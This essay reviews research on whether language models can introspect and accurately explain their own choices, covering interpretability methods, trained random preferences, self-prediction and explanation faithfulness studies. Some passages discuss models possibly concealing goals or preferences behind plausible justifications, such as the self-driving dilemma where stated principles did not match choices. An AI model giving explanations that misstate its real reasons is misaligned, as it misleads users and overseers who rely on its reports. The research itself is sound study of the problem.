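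But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose successful cases to publish, and say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that the components belong to the imitation rather than the original model. Two networks can give the same outputs for different reasons, so matching outputs don't guarantee that the imitation works like the original. They accept that experiments on the original reduce this problem, since the real model did answer "Sacramento," but they don't think the experiments eliminate it.

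The limits matter more for the claim that the model didn't carry than for the last-digit path, for which the researchers have direct evidence. A carrying step could be in the part of the model that the trace didn't capture. But the approximate path makes carrying unnecessary, because its estimate already takes the full size of both numbers into account. So the model's reply was probably wrong about carrying and certainly incomplete, though the researchers examined only a single sum in one older model.

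### What models can put into words

The reply about carrying might have been wrong because the model had no way to report its real method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tried to identify which part of a model's activations the model can report. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one point in the model affects its final layer, where they can read off the probability of each word. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

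$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activations in the last layer at the same or a later position. The average gives an activation pattern for each word in the model's vocabulary that tends to make the model more likely to write that word, now or later. Averaging picks out patterns that make a word available in many situations, rather than patterns that happen to produce it in one.

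In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer," its internal pattern for that word was strong. When the researchers swapped this pattern for the one for "rugby," the model reported that it had thought of rugby. It couldn't have been remembering its original choice, though it may not have chosen a sport until it was about to answer.

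The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part made up of these word patterns and the rest. The word patterns accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the representation, yet swapping them alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, adjusted to the same strength, did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the new concept from getting back into the word patterns.

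The researchers chose the word patterns because they affect which words a model writes, so their effect isn't surprising. It is more interesting that the other 93% had so little effect, because this shows that a model can represent a great deal about a concept in a form that contributes almost nothing to its reports.

Another experiment showed that a model can use information without having it ready to report. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers had asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but the pattern for "adjective" didn't appear. When they had instead asked which part of speech would come next, the pattern appeared while the model was still reading the passage.

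This is much like Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to at the time and have to infer the rest. A user usually asks "why?" after the model has chosen, and in the standard design a later question can't change the activations from earlier in the text. If those activations didn't hold the cause of the choice in a reportable form, the model must work it out again or fall back on what is typical. The experiment tested grammatical properties, and repeating it with reasons for choices would test whether the same holds for them.

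Some steps of a calculation appear in a form that the model could report. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared as it copied. If it later said it had squared 3 to get 9 and then subtracted 2, that might be a real report of the steps. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 seem harder to report, because no ordinary word means "a sum near 92." But the study didn't test 36 + 59, and its method covers only concepts that the model can write as a single token.

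According to Anthropic's summary, most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the word patterns. When the researchers kept Claude from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. If a choice results from the more automatic processing, the model may be no more able to explain its causes than a person is to explain how she recalled her mother's maiden name.

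### Identifying a state without explaining it

Another approach is to bypass the model's own report and have a second system describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld describe how they work. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single layer and writes a short description of them in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recreate the original activations. The researchers train both to make the recreation as accurate as possible, and measure success as

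$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the original, $\hat h$ the recreation and $\bar h$ the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. For three versions of Claude, the scores were about .6 to .8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that a description identifies the right activations. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If the second part said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only to the extent that the new wording pointed to different activations, regardless of whether the claim was true.

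Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Removing true claims generally did more damage than removing false ones, but among false claims, removing those related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the right topic. The removed claims were all about the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what a state does. Training didn't reduce the rate of made-up details.

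The argument applies more to the score than to how its inventors use it. They advise readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and they backed up each of their main findings with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, for example when someone suspects a model of hiding a goal and has no independent way to check.

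The verbalizer is an observer with direct access to the model's activations, while no observer in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had such access to a person's mind. It can still get the role of a state wrong, because its training does little to reward getting the role right. It also first learned to write descriptions from Claude's summaries of text, which stood in for what the model might be thinking. Its explanations of why a state is there may apply a theory about what a model would be doing with such a text. If so, direct access to a state would improve its descriptions of what the model was representing much more than its explanations of why the model made a choice.

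Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about a state's role one at a time. A researcher would change the claim in the description and see whether the recreated activations change. If they don't, the score gives the claim no support. If they do, she can add the difference to the original model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that the model was about to finish with "rabbit." They changed the word to "mouse" in the description and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

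## Invented preferences: models whose reasons no shared theory could supply

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have drawn both its wrong explanation of its sum and its right explanation of its diagnosis from a shared theory. To find out whether a model can report more about its choices than a shared theory would supply, researchers need a model that chooses for reasons nobody would guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such models in *Self-Interpretability* by training them to have random preferences.

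### Macbeth's condo

The researchers set up 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100, where a negative weight means the character wants less of that attribute. The character chose the option with the higher weighted sum, as in the study of renters, with all attributes rescaled to the same range.

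Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for size, 30 for ceiling height, 60 for natural light, −20 for quiet and 90 for walkability. Condo A scores .9, .5, .4, .8 and .3 on these attributes, and Condo B scores .2, .6, .5, .3 and .6. The weighted scores add up to −22 for A and 80 for B, so Macbeth chooses B, the smaller and noisier condo.

The researchers worked out 50 choices like this for each character and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000. The training text showed which option each character would take but never mentioned the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, each in a fresh conversation, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned most of what they could from the choices.

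Finally, in new conversations, the researchers told the model, for example, to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two condos. It had to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute without saying which condo it would take. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each character. These conversations contained no earlier choices from which the model could infer its weights.

These invented numbers show the comparison for Macbeth:

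| | Random weight | Weight recovered from choices | Trained model's report | Untrained model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −80 | −70 | −20 | 80 |
| Ceiling height | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Natural light | 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Quiet | −20 | −10 | 40 | 70 |
| Walkability | 90 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

The trained model's report correlates with the recovered weights at .55. The untrained model's report correlates at −.46 because it describes what most people want from a condo, including space and quiet, which this Macbeth dislikes.

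Common sense would guess the weights more accurately for a character whose random weights happened to be conventional, and less accurately for one whose weights were unusual. Over 100 characters, these cases should roughly cancel out, and they did. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the answers correlated only .10 (GPT-4o) and −.01 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the trained models were using. The trained models' own reports correlated .54 and .50 with those weights.

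This is a causal-theory control, and in one respect a better one than asking a stockbroker about the average broker, because a shared theory is almost no help in guessing random weights. The .10 correlation for GPT-4o is slightly above zero, perhaps because training didn't completely replace its conventional preferences, but it is too small to account for the .54. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe its preferences with some accuracy without relying on a shared theory.

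GPT-4o's reports were moderately accurate, accounting for about 29% of the variation in its weights. They were less accurate than the reports of people choosing between homes, whose reported and fitted weights correlated at about .80.

The models were also describing Macbeth's preferences, which they had learned from 50 of his choices. A model might form an impression of Macbeth during training, much like the observers who clicked through a stranger's choices of homes and then described the stranger. Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they point out that an outsider could also estimate the weights by asking the model to make enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

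### Teaching models to report

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately by showing them correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75.

The researchers used the original random weights as the correct answers, although a perfectly accurate report would give the slightly different weights the model had learned. The learned weights probably shifted toward common sense, so rewarding the model for reporting them might have taught it to guess what is conventional. The random weights contained no such pattern. The model could still have learned how to use the scale, for instance that strong dislikes are as common as strong likes, which might account for part of the gain.

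In a third experiment, the researchers tested the models on choices by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing cereal. They had not trained the models on these characters' preferences. Training the models to report raised the correlation between their reports and the weights behind these choices from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o, and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training helped the models explain both their ordinary decisions and the ones they had learned to make.

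The training clearly carried over to new choices, but what the models learned is less clear, because nobody had randomized these weights. A model that uses common sense to pick Jean Valjean's cereal can use it to explain the choice too, and the training may have made the model better at turning common sense into numbers. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that all but the smallest of the models they tested could report their weights better than chance before any training on preferences. They suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Researchers could measure how much common sense contributed in the third experiment by having another model guess the weights, then subtracting the accuracy of its guesses from the accuracy of the original model's reports.

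### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models on examples of a general habit, such as preferring risky options, without naming it. According to Lindsey, when they asked one of these models "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" the answer was "Risk-seeking." A shared theory about cautious, helpful assistants is unlikely to suggest that answer.

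This result, however, may have a simpler explanation than the result with random weights does. Training a model to prefer risky lotteries may strengthen everything it associates with risk, including the word. Atticus Wang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to its activations. The model still took risks and described itself as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended the analysis to models trained to write insecure code and models trained to play a word game, and also concluded that self-descriptions of this kind depend on a simple, easily adjusted pattern.

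Lindsey takes Wang's result as a sign that the self-description comes partly from introspection. The result fits the view that it involves no introspection at least as well, because one pattern could separately make both the risky lottery and the phrase "risk-seeking" more likely. This explanation is much less plausible for the random preferences, because 100 characters with five weights each make 500 separate numbers that no single concept connects.

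### Recalling a stored fact

Training might still have stored those numbers, or rough descriptions of them. A model that learns Macbeth's choices may also store the fact that he dislikes large condos and recall it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and say they did not test whether their models were introspecting.

Morris and Plunkett later compared such a model, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, to a person who correctly says that she judged how common something is by how easily examples came to mind, but says so only because she has read that people generally do this. They add that the difference matters in practice because training can't store a fact about every situation, so a model that relies on stored facts may describe itself badly in an unfamiliar one.

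The objection allows that a model may only recite its stored preference, as one broker recites a rule, or may use it to choose, as the other broker does. A renter may say she hates small apartments because her sister told her so years ago, and keep saying it after her taste has changed. Another renter may have decided that she needs space and choose apartments accordingly, so the reason she remembers is the reason she chose. The reports about Macbeth can't show whether a model recites its stored preference or uses it.

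Even the second renter isn't watching herself decide. As Singh and colleagues note, the reports in *Self-Interpretability* describe lasting preferences. The models gave these reports without having made any particular choice to explain.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

The first renter's explanation would go out of date when her taste changed. *Introspective Coupling* tested for something similar. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. In one task, it saw a multiple-choice question with a hint and had to say what it would answer without the hint. The researchers took the correct explanations from the model's behavior before training and never updated them.

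The model's behavior drifted during training, although the researchers also trained it to stay close to its original behavior. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% when it judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when it predicted whether it would refuse a request.

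The new behavior may have been easier to explain. To check this, the researchers trained another copy of the original model on the drifted model's explanations of the hint questions. This copy's explanations matched the drifted model's behavior 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the drifted model's own explanations.

In a further experiment, the researchers made up nonsense questions about fictitious things, so the model could have no prior opinion about the answers. They trained it to answer some of these questions without giving it explanations of the answers. It correctly explained its behavior 90.5% of the time on those questions and 79.8% of the time on new nonsense questions. A version without the nonsense training could predict this behavior only at chance. No shared theory covers such questions, and training could not have stored the model's answers to the new ones.

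The model may have done this by simulating itself. To say what it would answer without the hint, it can ignore the hint and work out an answer. A person can find out whether she would take a job at a lower salary by imagining the offer and noticing what she wants to say. An explanation produced this way is better than a stored fact in one respect, because it depends on the process that produces the answers and so changes when the behavior does. But the model learns only what it would do, without observing how it decides. In Singh and colleagues' terms, simulation can provide privileged access without any second-order computation.

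Simulation would also be a laborious way to find Macbeth's weights, because the model would have to simulate many choices and work out which weights fit them before writing its first number. *Introspective Coupling* is therefore good evidence that accurate self-explanations don't have to be stored descriptions, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o produced its reports.

The researchers looked for a link inside the model between its answers and its explanations by copying activations from one prompt into another. Changes that affected the model's answer also tended to affect its explanation, with a correlation of .89, compared with .20 in the original model. Even with a few worked examples in the prompt, the original model's explanations were correct only 14% to 18% of the time.

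The training didn't always produce explanations that kept up with changes in the model's behavior, either. When the researchers let the behavior drift freely, the model's explanations matched its old behavior better than its new behavior. When they replaced some of the correct explanations with random ones, the effect disappeared once the share of correct explanations fell to somewhere between 70% and 60%. But the effect survived when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, though accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers say they don't fully understand when the effect occurs.

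### Good choices, bad reports

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from the summer of 2024. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4, which other researchers can open up and examine. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, on the preferences of 100 characters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. They then looked for training settings that suited the largest model better and compared it at two points in training:

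| | Recovered and random weights | Recovered and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | .82 | .25 |
| After 3,000 steps | .92 | .83 |

At the first point, the model already chose much as Macbeth and the others would but could report little about why. If the model automatically stored a description as it learned to choose, its reports should have improved along with its choices. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, the reports even ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers can't yet explain.

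The .83 shows only what is possible, because the researchers picked the settings from 15 random combinations partly for the accuracy of the reports. They again tried 15 combinations with Gemma 4, and only some runs of the larger model, with 31 billion weights, produced both good choices and good reports. Gemma's reports either improved together with its choices, with no delay, or stayed poor.

Atkinson and colleagues think that whether a model reports its preferences accurately depends on where in the model those preferences end up. A model processes text in successive layers. A preference that first appears in a late layer can still affect the choice between A and B, but it may appear too late for the parts of the model that describe preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the model that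 reported them accurately than in the one that didn't.

They then tested the idea with a 14-billion-parameter model that had reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers didn't help. This is some of the best evidence about why a model might act on a preference it can't describe, though it doesn't explain why the larger model's preferences moved to earlier layers.

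The researchers also asked whether choosing and reporting used the same stored preferences. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and trained both models in a pair on the same new character. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contribution averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, the inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the other task.

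This suggests that an accurate model is more like the renter who chooses by her stated preference than the one who repeats what her sister said. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. The researchers suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator," which reports the right weights through a process unconnected to its choices.

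Neither study of random preferences included the much larger models that companies were selling by late 2026. These models might report their preferences more accurately, since only the largest of the newer models tested gave accurate reports, but that would need testing.

### Ordinary explanations

A model that can report a trained preference may not do so when a user asks why it picked a restaurant. In the experiments with random weights, the question listed the five attributes that mattered and asked for a number for each. Users normally ask an open question, so the model has to come up with the reason itself.

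*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. But its average score when asked to list its constraints fell from .48 to .16 out of 5. Its self-reports still predicted its behavior better than a classifier that read its activations, so the researchers conclude that its difficulty was with listing the constraints on request. Nisbett and Wilson likewise expected people to find open questions harder.

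*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It concludes that models without special training describe themselves in generic terms, as the shared-theory account predicts. Training helped models predict how readily they agree, but it also changed that tendency and did not consistently help them predict others, such as flattering the user. Models that had learned to simulate their own answers barely improved at describing their general tendencies.

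In *The Quine Test* (2026), ten models made 110 choices between pairs of options and described themselves in 100 to 2,000 words. Reading a description did not, on average, bring a second model's choices closer to those of the model described. But when researchers had given a model its preferences through an explicit policy, its self-description worked almost as well as the policy. The failure of the ordinary descriptions is hard to interpret, because a description could be accurate but too vague for another model to follow. Still, the models' descriptions evidently conveyed preferences much better when the models had received those preferences in words.

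Researchers could easily extend the experiment with random weights to ordinary explanations. After the model playing Macbeth chooses the smaller, noisier condo, they could ask it, "Why did you choose that one?" If it says that it wanted less space, it is using what it learned about Macbeth. If it praises the natural light and the walkable neighborhood, it may still be telling the truth, since Macbeth likes both. The answer would be more informative if people normally disliked every attribute that favored the chosen condo, because a model that relied on shared theories would have to invent an advantage.

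## A model's own explanation against another model's

Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge without giving it unusual preferences, by comparing it with an observer, as Nisbett and Bellows did in their job applicant study. A second language model can be a well-informed observer because it can read everything the first model read, and researchers can train it on thousands of the first model's answers. If the first model still predicts or explains its own behavior better, it probably has information that the observer lacks.

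### Predicting one's own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of responses they had not yet given. For example, a model might be given "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. If it would have written "Fuji," the correct answer was "u." Other questions asked whether it would continue a number series with an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked." They didn't let the models write out any reasoning, and they checked each prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation.

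Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior:

| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
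|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The trained models could also partly predict how likely their various responses were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its second character is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" about that often. Training Llama on its own behavior reduced its average error on such questions from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples gave only the single most likely answer, so Llama could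 not have learned these probabilities directly from them.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

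These results are hard to explain if the models were relying on a shared theory of what language models tend to write, because GPT-4o could have applied that theory to Llama equally well. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself, first working out what it would write and then picking out the second character. When GPT-4o uses this method to predict Llama's answer, it gets its own answer instead. Simulating itself would let a model predict what it will write without learning why it writes it.

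Simulation would also explain where the models failed. Even after training, they couldn't predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A model can perhaps work out one word before it starts writing, but probably not a whole story.

### Near twins as observers

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data, so GPT-4o may be a poor observer of Llama for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used observers much more similar to the models they observed. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

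In the first experiment, the models compared a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that was nearly identical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks." Researchers can measure a model's preference between them directly, from the probability it gives each sentence:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the models questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly each model favored one answer. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model.

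The researchers analyzed 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed often enough to reveal any advantage a model had in reporting its own probabilities. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was at most .25, which was not significantly higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a twin or another model from the same family. Only the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities was significantly lower, by .03. After the researchers accounted for how similar each pair of models was, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words that had no correct continuation.

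The models usually identified the grammatical sentence with both methods, so they had not just misunderstood the question. They seem to use partly separate knowledge to write grammatical sentences and to answer questions about grammar, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers with one method and described another.

Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why Binder and colleagues found an advantage and they didn't. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and didn't control for similarity between models. Because of the second reason, the experiment is worth repeating with a near twin of Llama as the observer. If the twin predicted Llama as well as Llama did, the advantage would depend on being built like Llama and wouldn't require Llama to have a special link to its own states.

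But such a result wouldn't show that Llama lacks access to its own states. If a woman can guess what her identical twin is thinking, her twin is no less aware of it. The more alike two models are, the smaller the advantage either can have over the other in predicting itself. In the grammar experiment, models that differed only in their random starting weights had such similar probabilities that the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish that similarity from a model's similarity to itself. A larger advantage was possible over less similar relatives, but none appeared, so the result is still good evidence that models without special training lack one. It also doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves poorly before training.

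### Guessing the temperature

When a model writes, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks words other than its favorite. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of writing that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "gray" scores 2 and "violet" scores 1, "gray" is about 7 times as likely as "violet" at a temperature of 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

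Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature as a test of introspection because people have nothing like it, so a model can't answer by imitating human reports. They had Gemini write a short sentence and judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. Gemini was sometimes right, and they counted its correct answers as minimal introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the answer.

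In the paper that includes the thermometer example, Song and colleagues tested how much such answers depend on the temperature. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The sentence had to be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), and the temperature ranged from 0 to 2. Whatever the temperature, the models' answer was nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three of the four models also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about elephants.

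The models apparently relied on the theory that high temperatures produce wild sentences. This is roughly true, but here the sentences were wild because of the request.

The researchers then gave all four models each sentence and a description of the request behind it, and had them guess the temperature of the model that wrote it. The writer did no better than the other models, and none of them beat random guessing. The other models therefore matched the writer only because the writer had no useful information about its own temperature.

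The model that wrote the text could in principle have had an advantage in inferring the temperature. The temperature takes effect only after a model has computed its scores, so the model can't read the setting directly. But its activations from earlier in the text contain its predictions, so it could detect that it had written several words to which it had assigned low probability. An outside model would have only its own predictions.

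### What counts as cheaper

Song and colleagues proposed their criterion, which is based on the amount of computation needed, to separate cases like this from real introspection. Suppose a model finds its temperature by privately composing a sentence and judging how wild it is. An outsider could ask the model for a sentence and judge that with no more computation, so the model has not introspected. But if the model could report something that an outsider could learn only through a computationally intensive analysis of its activations, that would count as introspection. Only the amount of computation matters, so the speed of the hardware makes no difference. Song and colleagues would allow an exception for trivial facts, such as the value of a single neuron.

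Binder and colleagues' models don't seem to meet this standard. An outsider can find the second character of Llama's response by giving Llama the prompt and reading the output. That takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the character, and is far more reliable than Llama's 48.5% accuracy. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence of privileged self-access. Whether it counts as evidence depends on whether the outsider may run the model or can only learn from its past behavior. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, require only that the model's internal states contain the information and that someone who sees only its text can't reliably recover it.

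The stricter criterion reflects why people would want a model to introspect. An explanation is most useful when it saves people from running the model repeatedly. If a model explains one diagnosis well, a doctor should be able to predict its diagnoses of similar patients.

### From an explanation to the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much explanations help with this. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of related questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, three covered employees who might quit, people's incomes and a bank's marketing campaign, and one consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

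In a typical case, a model read a description of a patient, said whether he had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the description and the answer, along with a description of another patient who differed in one or two respects. It guessed the first model's answer for this second patient, then guessed again after reading the explanation. If the explanation cited age as decisive, and the second patient differed only in age, the predictor had good reason to expect a different answer.

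Except in the dilemmas, each pair of cases came from a single existing dataset. These datasets record real people, except for the one about employees, which is synthetic. When researchers instead create the second case by changing one fact in the first, they can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

The researchers used five predictors and averaged their accuracy. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provided:

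$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanations raise accuracy from .80 to .86, the gain is .06/.20 = .30, so the predictors make 30% fewer mistakes. The same six-point rise from .40 to .46 gives a gain of only .06/.60 = .10. The gain is negative if the explanations make the predictions worse.

Every model's explanations helped overall. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a Gemma model with only 4 billion weights. It was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the researchers found no clear trend among the commercial models.

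A gain of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of an explanation is true. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because the models didn't always answer the same question in the same way. Even always predicting the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.6% from its explanations. Some of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the first model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, depending on the predictor, and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Almost any sensible explanation might have had some of this effect by making the original answer seem more secure.

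### Four men and four women

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, which may be a little too strong, since some of the predictors might have guessed wrong without the explanation too.

In one of these cases, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures." When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this pair of questions.

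If GPT-5.2 had followed its principle, it would have continued both times. Both choices make sense if it was sparing the women. Its explanation is what we would expect on the shared-theory account, because a rule against intervening is a familiar and respectable reason for staying on course, and it fit the first choice. The predictors therefore had no reason to doubt the explanation.

GPT-5.2 may instead have been offering a justification, or concealing a preference that its training had taught it not to express. The switch may also have been chance, since the choice may have been close and each model answered each question only once. Claude made the same switch, which makes chance less likely, but this is one pair of questions, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

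Their broader results provide little evidence of concealment. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had no such effect. If the models had been hiding social biases, we would expect the opposite. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they had used the facts most relevant to the task.

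The dilemmas produced by far the least useful explanations. Their average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For all the Gemma models, explanations of the dilemmas made the predictors less accurate, and for one Gemma model they made 30% more mistakes. The common-source problem could explain this difference. A model may diagnose diabetes using the same medical beliefs that it cites in its explanation, so its diagnosis and explanation would agree even if it had no access to its reasons. Moral principles determine a model's choices less reliably, but a model can nearly always find one to justify its choice. The datasets also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers built the pairs, so the common-source problem is only one possible explanation.

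### How much other models could have said

To find out whether there was anything special about a model explaining itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family:

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
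|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Some differences are off by a tenth because of rounding.)

The researchers emphasize the last column. In every family, a model's own explanations were better by a statistically significant margin, and they conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. An unrelated model would therefore also have said most of what made an explanation useful, as the shared-theory account predicts. Because the predictors were right about 70% of the time without any explanation, even the 4.3-point advantage amounts to only about one more correct prediction in 80.

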